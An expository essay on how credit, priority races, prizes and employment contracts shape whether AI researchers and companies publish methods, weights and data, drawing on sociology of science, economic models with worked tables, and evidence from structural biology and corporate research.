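# How scientific prizes and credit systems shape openness in AI research

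## Openness, credit and who decides what is published

Science rewards researchers partly with recognition. Other researchers cite their work, journals and conferences accept it, committees give it prizes, and universities hire and promote them based on the resulting record. Most of this recognition comes only after scientists make their work public, so the reward system also encourages them to share results that others can use. AI research fits this system awkwardly because many of its leading researchers work for companies that can gain by keeping results private.

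Suppose two people independently find a way to train a language model (a system that learns to produce text from a very large body of example text) with half the usual computing power. One is a junior professor who needs publications to win promotion and can normally post a paper without her university's approval. The other is an engineer at an AI company, which owns the method and decides whether he may write about it. If both publish, both get credit for the discovery and give up a head start, but the head start the engineer gives up belongs to his employer.

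Universities and AI companies can have very different written terms for publishing research. Under the American Association of University Professors' *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, university teachers have complete freedom to do research and publish the results, so long as they perform their other duties adequately. The AI company xAI described its own terms in its *Complaint* (2025), which opened a trade-secrets lawsuit against a former engineer. Every xAI employee must sign an agreement not to publish confidential information unless the job requires it or a company officer expressly authorises it. The accusations against the engineer are one party's allegations, but the contract terms are the company's standard ones.

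### What openness consists of

Openness is how much of a piece of research outsiders can read, check and reuse. Disclosure is the act of making one part of it public. An AI developer can decide separately whether and when to announce a result, describe the method, and release the code, the data or the trained model. Releasing the trained model means releasing its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A model has "open weights" if anyone can download them. Someone with the weights can run and modify the model, but also needs the data and the training code to repeat the training or find out where some odd behaviour came from.

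Three releases from 2023 and 2024 show that AI developers can publish some parts of a model and withhold others. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report without outside peer review. The report gave GPT-4's scores on professional exams and standard tests but left out the model's size, design, training data and training method; OpenAI cited competition and safety. Outsiders could use GPT-4 only through OpenAI's services. In March 2024, about five months after the main phase of training had ended, xAI released the weights of its model Grok-1, with the code needed to run it and a licence that allowed commercial use. It did not release the training data or training code. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation in Seattle, had released much more of a smaller model called OLMo in February 2024. It published the weights, the training data, the code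 for training and testing, and copies of the model saved during training.

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), published by the Linux Foundation, lists 17 components of a model release and ranks releases in three cumulative classes of openness. The lowest, "Open Model", requires the model's architecture and final weights, a technical report or research paper, evaluation results, and short descriptive documents about the model and its data. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, along with the evaluation data. Only the top class, "Open Science", requires the training datasets and a full research paper.

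This kind of ladder starts with the release of weights, which limits its use for studying credit. A company that publishes a thorough research paper but no weights falls outside all three classes, although rivals may learn more from the paper than from the weights, and the paper will earn its authors more citations. The 17 components also leave out timing, yet a method published after an embargo (a fixed delay before a finished paper may go public) is worth less to competitors than the same method on the day of discovery. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, instead describes the separate dimensions of openness without producing a ranking. The proceedings also note that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, took 11 of the components and attached licensing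 conditions to them for its proposed definition of open-source AI. People who call a model "open" may therefore mean different things.

### Forms of credit

Credit is recognition by other researchers that a person or group made a contribution. It comes in several forms, and different people award them.

Priority is recognition as the first to reach a result. A field grants it informally, by citing researchers and naming theorems or methods after them, and by custom it goes to whoever published first. Authorship means being listed on a paper as one of its authors. The research team decides whom to list and in what order, following the conventions of its field. Authorship brings little prestige alone, but researchers need it to get credit for a paper's citations. Citations come from later authors and can accumulate for decades. Acceptance at a prestigious venue brings credit faster, because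 editors and peer reviewers decide within months. A hiring committee can therefore use it to judge work too recent to have gathered citations. In AI, the venues that count are mostly conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML. Prizes are the scarcest form of credit. A committee gives a recognition prize, such as a Nobel, for work already done, while the sponsor of an inducement prize promises a reward in advance to whoever solves a stated problem.

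Promotion policies give a rough measure of what counts in an academic career. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) covers 532 policies on promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries, weighted by each country's number of active researchers. About 97% of the policies assessed research outputs. The number of publications appeared in 61%, and awards in between 60% and 70%. Citations were much less common, appearing in 26% of universities' policies and 33% of national ones. The most common numerical measure was patents, at 63%. A patent gives its holder exclusive rights over an invention in return for a public description of it, so the same promotion rules that reward professors for sharing their findings also reward them for restricting the use of some of them.

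These figures record whether a policy mentions a criterion, not how heavily a committee weighs it, and one good paper may outweigh ten forgettable ones. Lim and colleagues also left out commercial employers. A company can promote an engineer for work that outsiders never see, so engineers there have less need to publish unless they are thinking of applying for a professorship.

### Merton's norms, and how a norm differs from an incentive and a rule

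The classic account of why scientists give their findings away comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), he described four norms that scientists hold one another to. The one that bears on openness is "communism", by which he meant common ownership. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, race or class of the person making it. Disinterestedness means that scientists answer to expert colleagues who can test their results, which keeps private interest in check whatever their motives. Organized skepticism means suspending judgement until one has examined the evidence.

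Under this norm a finding belongs to the scientific community, because its discoverer built on the work of others. The discoverer keeps only recognition and esteem. Boyle's law is named after Boyle, but neither he nor his heirs ever had a say in who could use it. Merton used this to explain why scientists fight over who was first, which had long looked like vanity. If recognition is the only property they have in their discoveries, it is natural that they fight over it. He also concluded that secrecy violates the norm even when it isn't selfish. His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Later readers admired his talent but thought him somewhat antisocial.

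Merton considered the scientific norm of sharing findings incompatible with the way businesses treat technology as private property. He quoted an 1897 American court decision under which an inventor may withhold an invention from the public. He also noted that some scientists had begun to patent their work to make sure that the public could use it.

Scientists may publish because of the norm or because publishing benefits them, and telling these motives apart takes some care. The philosopher Remco Heesen, in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017), uses Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. A pattern of behaviour is a social norm in a group if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it provided that enough others follow it and enough others expect them to, perhaps with penalties for those who do not. The condition about expectations is decisive. Where people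 drive on the right, a driver will keep right to avoid a collision, even if nobody thinks she ought to. Sharing food is plausibly different, since many people would keep theirs if nobody expected them to share.

An incentive makes an action worthwhile to someone whether or not others expect it. Heesen takes the incentive for scientists to be credit, which advances their careers and so determines their income and status. Scientists have other interests too, but those vary from person to person. They would almost certainly publish a finished discovery even if no colleague expected it, because they get credit only once they publish. Philosophers disagree about unfinished work. Michael Strevens holds that credit-seeking scientists would keep it to themselves unless a norm required them to share it, while Heesen holds that the credit available for intermediate results is often enough to make them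 share it.

A rule here means a written requirement that an organisation can enforce, such as a promotion policy or a clause in an employment contract. People subject to it must comply whether or not their colleagues approve. A researcher can easily face three pressures at once, believing that findings should be public, wanting credit for them, and working under a contract that forbids both publishing them and claiming credit.

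There is decent evidence that academics hold the norm of sharing their work. *To be Scientific is to be Communist* (Bright and Heesen, 2023) reviews surveys in which more than 75% of scientists endorsed each of Merton's norms, while at most about 25% endorsed the opposing principles. Support for sharing ran as high as 95%. People overstate their virtues in surveys, but Heesen reads the evidence as showing that most scientists do consistently share their work. A survey of 633 South Korean scientists found signs, among the younger ones, of growing tension between the norm and the commercial use of academic science.

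Bright and Heesen argue that the incentive to share is central to academic research but at best incidental to commercial research, so work that a company withholds from other researchers' scrutiny does not count as science, or counts only to a degree. They say they chose this test in order to criticise commercial research. Their examples come mainly from industries such as drugs and tobacco, where firms hid findings that would have hurt sales. An AI company that keeps a training method secret usually does so because the method works and a rival would copy it. The charge of misleading the public, which gives their argument much of its force, therefore fits this case poorly, but their complaint that outsiders cannot check the work or build on it still applies.

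### How the decision passes to the employer

An employment contract shifts the choice about disclosure to the employer, first through ownership. When someone writes a paper or a program as part of a job, Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which covers copyright, treats the employer as its author and gives the employer all the rights, unless both sides have signed a written agreement to the contrary. A company can therefore own a paper that credits its engineer as the author. Universities commonly leave the copyright in scholarly articles to the academics who write them. Inventions made on the job usually belong to the employer too. In a summary of the standard agreements, the law firm Perkins Coie describes a clause by which the employee irrevocably assigns inventions to the company.

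Copyright protects a text's wording but not its ideas, so owning the text would not let a company stop an engineer from explaining the idea at a conference. Confidentiality clauses can prevent this. The xAI agreement covers ideas, processes, discoveries, know-how and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to the company's disadvantage, and it continues to bind employees after they leave. In a class action that Fortune (2016) reported, an anonymous Google product manager alleged that Google's agreements went further and treated as confidential anything relating to the company that was "not generally known". That wording would cover every unpublished research result.

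Yet Google's researchers published prolifically in those years. In 2017 they described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a paper that any competitor could read. A sweeping confidentiality clause makes silence the default, but the company can still choose to allow publication. Many firms make that choice through publication review, an internal process in which managers, and often lawyers, decide whether, when and in what form work may be published. xAI has also used its discretion over what to release. It gave away the weights of Grok-1, then later listed model weights among its trade secrets in its complaint, alongside training data and tuning methods.

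Trade-secret law gives the reviewers a reason to be cautious. As xAI's complaint sets out, American federal law protects information only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and the information draws economic value from not being generally known. A company that publishes a training method permanently loses that protection for it. If the company keeps the method secret, it can still decide to publish later, at least until someone else finds the same thing.

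When a company's researcher publishes a paper, the researcher earns the credit, but the company bears most of the loss if rivals benefit. A professor weighs the credit she would receive against the advantage rivals would gain from reading the paper, since the lead she gives up is her own. A company weighs that advantage against the reputation the paper would bring it. The researcher's credit matters to the company only insofar as a frustrated researcher might leave or a good one might refuse to join. If the advantage to rivals outweighs the company's gain in reputation, but the researcher's share of the loss is smaller than the credit, the researcher will want to publish and the company will want to refuse. The researcher's contract then settles which of them prevails.

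Pay narrows the gap somewhat. The compensation xAI gave the engineer it later sued included stock options and shares, and an employee who holds stock loses a little when a rival catches up. But employees can sell their shares, and secret work leaves no published record for them to carry from one job to the next. Because the duty of confidence outlasts the job, a researcher who leaves after five unpublished years cannot even describe that work to the next employer.

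## Priority: when being first rewards disclosure and when it rewards silence

University researchers can usually decide when to publish. The standard explanation for why most publish promptly is the priority rule, under which the first scientist to publish a result gets the credit and later ones get little or none. In a 1957 study of scientists' quarrels over who had been first, Merton quoted the French scientist François Arago, who held that "'about the same time' proves nothing" and that priority could depend on hours or even minutes.

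This harsh rule may still serve the public, as the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). Credit for a result goes to whoever reaches it first, and only publication proves who that was. Researchers who want credit therefore publish as fast as they can, and everyone else gets to use the result. The argument applies to people whose main reward is credit. Their earlier paper, *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), contrasted scientists with a "technological community" that cares about the income private owners can draw from a discovery, and those owners may earn more by keeping it secret.

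In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens instead explains the priority rule as a way of dividing researchers among competing research programmes in the way that benefits society most. If he is right, society has a reason to keep the rule even where it does nothing for openness.

### How well the premises hold

Academics probably want credit, since their careers depend on it. Company researchers may want it just as much, but their employers can lose from disclosure. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) analysed this tension in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*.

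It is harder to establish whether credit really goes to the first team, because losers often abandon their projects and, in most fields, it is hard to tell whether two teams were doing the same thing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided both problems by studying structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals require these researchers to deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before the paper appears. The archive then hides the deposit until about the date of publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein could therefore look for separate teams that had deposited the same structure before either could see the other's. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, the team whose structure came out first had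 scooped the other.

Being scooped did moderate harm. Scooped papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations, which left them with 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers were published, since it shrank to 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. Scooped researchers' later work also drew 20% fewer citations (34% fewer for novices). These penalties would be overstated if better teams won more often, but Hill and Stein found the outcomes hard to predict from the teams' records and adjusted for the differences they could observe.

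The split also depended on reputation. A high-reputation lab that scooped a low-reputation one took 65% of the two papers' citations, but a low-reputation lab that scooped a high-reputation one took only 46%, less than the lab it beat. Hill and Stein expect the penalty for being scooped to vary between fields. It may be smaller in economics, where two papers on the same question are less interchangeable than two structures of one protein, and larger in pure mathematics, where a repeated result has less value than a repeated experiment.

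Scientists can also prove they were first without publishing openly. In 1610 Galileo used an anagram to announce that he had seen Saturn as a "triple star" (he had glimpsed its rings). The anagram gave rivals nothing they could use, but once he revealed the solution, it would show that he had known this at that date. Merton recounted the episode in 1957 as an early sign of how much scientists cared about priority. Deposit dates in the Protein Data Bank serve a similar purpose, because they record when a team submitted its structure without revealing what the structure looks like. Galileo and the structural biologists still had to publish eventually to get credit, but they could protect a claim for some time without helping anyone else.

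### Results that help rivals

The argument that priority rewards disclosure is strongest for finished results. Many results are steps towards something bigger, and a scientist who publishes one helps every competitor get there sooner. Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, concludes that the priority rule gives scientists reason to hide their data, techniques and half-formed ideas before a discovery, and reason to publish everything without delay once they have made it. He regards the period before discovery as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person does better by not cooperating. His remedy is a social contract among scientists to share.

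The invention of the laser shows that both disclosure and silence carry risks. As Boyer (2014) recounts in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out the principle of the laser by the summer of 1958 but not built one. They published the idea and applied for a patent. Gordon Gould filed a similar application a few months later and lost to their earlier claim, so moving quickly won them the patent. But their paper also set off a race among American laboratories and gave competitors crucial help, and in May 1960 Theodore Maiman built the first working laser. If Schawlow and Townes had kept quiet, they might have built the first laser but lost the patent.

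### A two-stage race

The simplest case of a game that Heesen analysed helps show what can lead a team to disclose a result or keep it secret. In this hypothetical example, two equally fast teams are working on a project with two steps, which they must complete in order. The first to publish step one earns credit c1, and the first to publish step two earns c2. Completion times are random, and time already spent on a step does not bring its solution any closer. Team A has just finished step one and knows that team B has not.

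If A publishes, it collects c1 immediately. B can then start step two when A does, so each has an even chance of winning it, and A's expected credit is c1 + c2/2.

If A withholds the result, it works on step two while B is still on step one. Half the time A finishes first and takes all the credit. The other half, B completes step one, and each team then has an even chance at step two. Silence therefore raises A's chance of winning step two from one half to three quarters, a gain worth c2/4, but it puts c1 at risk. If B would publish step one on reaching it, A loses c1 half the time, for an expected loss of c1/2. If B would also keep quiet, A loses c1 only when B wins the whole project, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected loss is c1/4. Publishing is therefore better against a sharing rival if c1 is more than half of c2, but against a secretive rival only if c1 is more than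 c2.

The table gives A's expected credit when step one earns 30 and step two earns 50, and when a prize adds 20 to the credit for step two.

| Team A's choice | Expected credit | Step two earns 50 | Step two earns 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish step one | c1 + c2/2 | 55 | 65 |
| Withhold; B would publish | c1/2 + 3c2/4 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| Withhold; B would withhold; A knows it is ahead | 3(c1 + c2)/4 | 60 | 75 |
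| Withhold; B would withhold; A cannot see B's progress | 2(c1 + c2)/3 | 53.3 | 66.7 |

Without the prize, A expects 55 from publishing. Withholding would bring 52.5 if B shares its work and 60 if B keeps it secret, so A does better by doing whatever it expects B to do. But credit alone would not sustain a closed norm, because once B has caught up, it would expect 55 from publishing step one and only 40 from staying silent. A can count on B's silence only if something else, such as an employer's policy, keeps B from publishing.

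The figure of 60 also depends on A knowing that it is ahead, which secretive teams often cannot tell. B was as likely as A to reach step one first, and half the times it did, it would have finished the whole project before A reached this point. That leaves a one-in-three chance that B has already finished step one and said nothing. Withholding is then worth 53.3, so publishing is again the better choice. With this credit, researchers who are free to choose and cannot see each other's progress do best by publishing. If a company is known to require its staff to keep results secret, a rival that can tell it is ahead has less reason to publish, because it runs less risk of losing the credit for step one.

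With the prize, withholding yields more than sharing in every row, now even against a rival who shares (67.5 to 65). Any prize above 10 would be enough, because it makes step two worth more than twice as much as step one. A sponsor who rewards only the complete solution can therefore lead researchers to withhold results in a field where ordinary credit had kept them sharing.

Outsiders lose out when competing teams keep their results secret. In a two-step project where each team working alone would average a year per step, two teams that share their results will finish in a year on average, and two that don't will take a year and a quarter. Everyone else learns of the first step after about six months if the teams share, but only at the end of the project if they don't.

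### How far the result generalises

Boyer reached much the same threshold in a model where two scientists each have a fixed probability p of completing a step in each period. If all steps are equally hard and earn equal credit, a scientist does better by publishing each step immediately than by saving them all for the end, however long the project is. This holds even though the model assumes that a published step lets the rival catch up completely, leaving the discoverer no advantage from private know-how. But in a two-step project, a scientist does better by withholding the first step if the second earns more than (2 − p)/(1 − p) times as much credit. That ratio is about two when research is hard and p is small, and three when p is one half.

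Difficulty affects disclosure in the same way. If the second step is more than about twice as easy as the first, a scientist who has completed the first does better to keep it secret, since the second will take little extra work. Boyer suggests giving preliminary steps more recognition, and adds that scientists would also benefit from publishing half-sized steps if a journal would accept them.

Heesen allowed for any number of teams, working at different speeds on steps of different difficulty. His central condition, "Proportional Credit", requires that, for every team, the credit for a step multiplied by the team's speed on that step never rises from one step to a later one, so a month of expected work must not earn more near the end of a project than near the beginning. Where this holds, teams that maximise credit publish every step as soon as they finish it, whether or not they can see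 one another's progress. Heesen also proved that no other pattern is stable, because at least one team could always gain by changing what it does.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The race with credits of 30 and 50 doesn't meet it, yet publishing is still the better choice when progress is hidden. Heesen cites a looser condition from Banerjee and colleagues, which gives the same threshold of one half when two teams are equally fast.

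In one of Heesen's examples the condition fails, and both teams withhold their work without benefiting from it. Two equal teams can earn 16 credits for each of two steps, but the second step takes a third as long as the first. Each team does slightly better by withholding: it expects 17 credits instead of 16 if the other team shares, and 16 instead of 15 if the other withholds. Both therefore withhold and expect 16, the same as if both had shared, while everyone else waits longer for the results.

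Heesen also modelled scientists who, more realistically, do not calculate their best strategy. They usually repeat what they did last time, occasionally try the alternative, and keep it if it earned more credit. Under Proportional Credit, they too end up sharing almost all the time. History is at least consistent with this account. Scientists already cared about priority in Galileo's day, half a century before the first scientific journals appeared in 1665 and helped establish the norm of open communication.

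Proportional Credit may well fail in practice. Heesen concedes that scientists tend to receive credit for the social value of a result rather than its difficulty, and that whoever puts the pieces together may get an outsized share. Strevens objects that much useful material never earns credit. Raw data and the details of experimental methods rarely make a paper, so Heesen's account gives scientists no incentive to share them. Heesen replies that scientists share far less of this material, so there may be no norm of sharing it to explain, and that anyone who wants it shared should give credit for sharing it.

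Strevens and Heesen also make different assumptions about failure. Strevens allows for projects that nobody ever completes, so sharing can increase the total credit available. In Heesen's game someone always finishes, and the teams only divide a fixed sum. Heesen leaves open whether his result would hold if there were a real chance that nobody finished. He proposes a test between the two accounts. If scientists share because of a contract among competitors, direct rivals should complain most when someone withholds a result. If they share for credit, rivals gain from the silence, and the people who complain most should be those working on neighbouring problems who needed the result.

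### What scientists do, and what they fear

How often scientists disclose results before publication varies by field. Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018), in *Prepublication Disclosure Of Scientific Results*, surveyed 7,103 active faculty researchers in nine fields. In seven of the fields, most researchers disclosed results before publication, though their reasons varied considerably. By contrast, 80% of the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed said they rarely or never circulated a paper before a journal published it. Historians of the field attribute this to projects that are expensive to carry out but easy for competitors to imitate once someone has paid for them. A method for training an AI model can also be expensive to develop and easy to imitate, so structural biology may be a better guide to AI companies than an average of all the sciences.

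Some of the secrecy probably comes from exaggerated fear. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had submitted a paper and might be scooped before it came out. The respondents put the risk at 27%, but the archive's records suggest it is 3%. They expected a scooped paper to have a 67% chance of publication and to receive 59% fewer citations than the paper that beat it. The actual figures were 85% and 21%.

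These beliefs matter because researchers act on the credit they expect. In the two-stage race, silence raised A's chance of winning step two by 25 percentage points. If the winner takes all 50 credits, that advantage is worth 12.5 credits. If the loser also finishes step two and collects 44% of the credit, as in the protein races, it is worth only 1.5. A team that shared the surveyed biologists' fears would value it at about 5. Better information about the real penalty for finishing second would therefore make some teams more willing to publish an intermediate step, even with the same reward system.

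The 21% penalty applies to teams that had already finished when they were scooped. Hill and Stein also found that teams scooped while still working took 1.4 years longer to get from their first experiments to a deposited structure than teams scooped at the end. The teams scooped earlier used the time to add structures and say more about what the protein does, and some built on the winner's published work. These changes offset part of a penalty that would otherwise have grown with the delay.

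### Haste

Where the priority rule makes scientists publish quickly, it may make them publish too soon. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, modelled a scientist who can improve a project by working on it longer but may lose the race in the meantime. Promising projects attract more competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst.

Hill and Stein could test this because the Protein Data Bank records objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. One measure, resolution, is roughly the sharpness of the picture, and researchers cannot manipulate it. To estimate how promising each protein looked before work began, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations its structure would receive, using facts such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th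 percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a substantial gap.

Hill and Stein's evidence points to competition as a cause of the low quality of promising protein structures, though important proteins might also be harder to solve. Adjusting for complexity made little difference to the link between promise and poor quality. Hill and Stein also looked at the structural genomics consortia, publicly funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. Only about 20% of the consortia's structures ever appear in journal articles, against more than 80% of everyone else's, so these teams have much less to gain from being first. If difficulty explained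 the low quality, the consortia should show the same pattern as other teams, but the link was weaker in their work. In a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project appeared. Those who thought it very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

The consortia also give reason to reconsider the first premise of the priority argument. Their scientists have little credit to gain from depositing structures for others to use, but they do it because it is their job. An employer or funder that wants openness can ask for it directly, and in this case doing so led to more careful work.

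Later teams usually repaired the rushed structures, so the lasting harm was more financial than scientific. Improving a structure nearly always requires a new experiment, which typically costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repairs since the archive opened in 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion when they allow for more uncertainty in the cost per structure. Some journals have begun to reduce the pressure by still considering scooped papers during a grace period, which gives the second team more credit and the first team less reason to hurry.

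## What a company gains and loses by letting its researchers publish

A journal's grace period helps a scooped university team, but it does nothing for a company researcher whose employer will not release the paper. The employer has good reason to refuse, since publishing can end both its lead over rivals and the work's trade-secret protection. Companies do still publish, and in return they may get recruits who are better or accept lower pay, useful research by outsiders, or higher sales of a product that the published idea makes more valuable.

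### Cheaper or better recruits

A company saves money if researchers accept lower pay for the right to publish. Ordinary salary data can hide this trade, because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. To avoid this problem, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, compares job offers made to the same person. Stern surveyed biologists finishing their first research posts at leading universities and medical centres. Sixty-six of them had more than one offer, 164 in all. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer let its researchers publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their earlier projects.

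Across different people, the more science-oriented jobs paid slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among offers to the same person, they paid less. Stern estimated this discount at 0.19 in the logarithm of salary, or 17%. *Scientific workforce* (Williams 2015), a set of lecture notes from an MIT economics course, puts it at about 20%. Stern found a similar pattern when he looked only at jobs outside universities.

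In Stern's model, the discount disappears when the researcher's share of the output added by openness is worth at least as much as he values openness itself. An employer that adopts the habits of academic science pays a researcher of ability γ a wage that differs from other employers' by γ(φβ − α), where α is how much the researcher values working that way, β is how much it adds to his output, and φ is the share of the added output that he can bargain for. Suppose, for a researcher with γ = 1, that openness adds $100,000 of output and that he values it at $50,000. If he can claim 30% of the added output, he earns $20,000 less than at a secretive firm. If rival offers let him claim 60%, he earns $10,000 more.

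Researchers may value publishing because they enjoy the recognition or because a public record helps them get their next job, and Williams points out that Stern's model allows for both. The reason matters to the employer because people who take a pay cut to build a public record may later ask for more money or leave, as Sauermann and Roach warn in *The Price of Silence*.

In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) also doubt that companies can count on the discount. They surveyed more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would refuse to give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They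 were also more expensive to hire than other candidates even where they could publish.

Stern observed real offers to a small group of biologists, while Sauermann and Roach asked a much larger group about hypothetical jobs, so neither result refutes the other. Together they suggest that a company can forbid publishing without paying much more if it hires people who care little about it, but that it then risks getting less able staff. A company that wants the most able researchers may have to let them publish and still pay them more.

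AI companies look at publications when they hire. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR makes rejected papers and reviewers' scores public, so they could compare accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

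Publications help a company find good people, but most of the papers it reads while recruiting come from universities and other firms, so it can benefit from them without publishing anything itself. When it does publish, it shows competitors which of its own staff are worth hiring.

### Research by outsiders

In 1990 the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why firms spend their own money on basic research when others can use the results. According to *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020), his answer was that research often produces commercially valuable findings, and even when it does not, it enables a firm to benefit from academic science. A company without its own researchers would struggle to judge which of thousands of new papers matter.

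Rosenberg's argument explains why firms do research, but not why they publish it. In 1995, Diana Hicks, who studies science policy, offered a reason. Much of what a laboratory knows is skills and unpublished detail that scientists trade informally. A company's papers show outsiders that its researchers have something to trade, which helps those researchers join the exchange.

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* that university knowledge affected established firms' research and development only when it reached them through inventions or people with PhDs. On that evidence, a large company gains more from hiring people with PhDs than from keeping up with the literature, and publishing helps mainly if it attracts them.

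Papers can also lead outsiders to do work that the company then uses. In 1986 two IBM researchers, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, published their discovery of a material that conducts electricity without resistance at an unusually high temperature, and laboratories around the world began to improve on it. In *Bread Upon the Waters*, Shvadron (2025) estimates that the 16 IBM patents citing the original paper were worth $146 million, and that another 563 IBM patents citing outside research that built on the paper were worth about $1.9 billion. Some of that value would no doubt have come to IBM anyway, since it was already a leader in the field.

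To separate the effect of outside attention from the promise of the research itself, Shvadron compared company papers that happened to appear in the same journal issue as prominent authors with papers that did not. Journals group papers into issues more or less at random, and before readers moved online, an issue with prominent authors drew more attention to everything else in it. Using American companies' publications from 1990 to 2012, he found that when outsiders built on a firm's work, the firm went on to do more research, patented more successfully and kept more of its researchers. The finding on retention goes against the fear that publishing mainly helps competitors poach staff. The benefits were larger for firms with patents and research capacity in the same area, which could do more with what outsiders discovered.

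### Owning what the idea needs

A company loses little by giving away an idea if rivals cannot profit from it without something only the company has, which economists call a complementary asset. Such assets may explain why AI companies published so much during the 2010s, when big firms in other industries were leaving basic research to universities. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, found that firms had significantly increased their presence in AI research even as companies in general were cutting back on research.

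Philipp Hartmann and Joachim Henkel proposed in 2020 that the missing asset was data. A better method for ranking search results is of limited use to a company without records of what millions of people searched for and clicked on. Hartmann's thesis, *Profiting from Artificial Intelligence*, develops this argument but claims only that data partly explains the rise in corporate AI research. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) reports that Hartmann and Henkel also found no significant difference in quality between companies' and universities' AI research. So companies were not just publishing second-rate work, although comparing published papers cannot show what they held back.

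Computing power can also protect a company that publishes its methods. A company that rents out computers, or makes the chips inside them, earns more when other people adopt a method that needs a lot of computation. Data protects a language model developer less than it protects a search engine company, because much of the training text comes from the public web, where rivals can collect it too. If rivals also have comparable computers, the method is one of the few advantages left, and the company loses much more by publishing it.

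### When rivals use the research

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer measured this cost by matching the scientific publications of 3,807 American manufacturing firms to patents between 1980 and 2015. They counted research as used internally when the firm's own patent cited its paper, and as a "spillout" when a competitor's patent did. In their model, an extra dollar of research is worth spending if it cuts the cost of the firm's own inventions by more than a dollar plus the profit lost to rivals who use the findings to invent more. Consistent with the model, research added more to a firm's stock-market value when its own patents used it and less when rivals' patents did, and firms published less when rivals were more likely to use their science.

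Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect, though the pattern held when they compared each firm with itself over time. Their best-known example is Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com profited from discoveries that Xerox failed to sell, but the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business, earned back the cost of the centre.

For companies, the risks of publishing have grown relative to the benefits. In 1990, a firm's research was about as likely to be cited in a rival's patents as in its own, but by 2015 it was twice as likely to be cited in a rival's, according to *The risk of research* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of a study by Arora and colleagues. They suggest that this may help explain why research has become a smaller share of corporate research and development. However, they measured research by counting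 publications, so a firm that closed its laboratory would look the same in their data as one that kept it open and stopped publishing. That difference matters for an AI company, which can respond to rivals by continuing its research without publishing it.

### A worked decision

A hypothetical company employs 100 researchers who could each earn $1 million a year but will accept 15% less if they may publish. Letting them publish saves the company $15 million a year. Without the papers, rivals would need four months to work out the year's new methods, and each month of that delay is worth $5 million to the company. Publishing immediately would therefore cost $20 million, which is more than it saves, so the company withholds the work.

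The company would break even if researchers accepted 20% less pay, which is as large a discount as Williams's reading of Stern implies. It would also publish if that attracted better researchers whose work was worth over $5 million more a year.

An embargo changes the result because rivals have the methods by month four anyway, so a paper released in month six gives nothing away. Researchers prefer prompt publication, so their discount is assumed to shrink by one percentage point for each month they wait. The table shows the company's annual gain compared with never publishing, including the case where rivals need six months to get the methods.

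| Embargo | Saving on pay | Gain if rivals need four months | Gain if rivals need six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15m | −$5m | −$15m |
| Two months | $13m | $3m | −$7m |
| Four months | $11m | $11m | $1m |
| Six months | $9m | $9m | $9m |

If the company knew that rivals needed exactly four months, it would choose a four-month embargo. A six-month embargo costs it $2 million more in pay but prevents a $10 million loss if rivals are slower, so it is the better choice when the chance of rivals being slower is above one in five.

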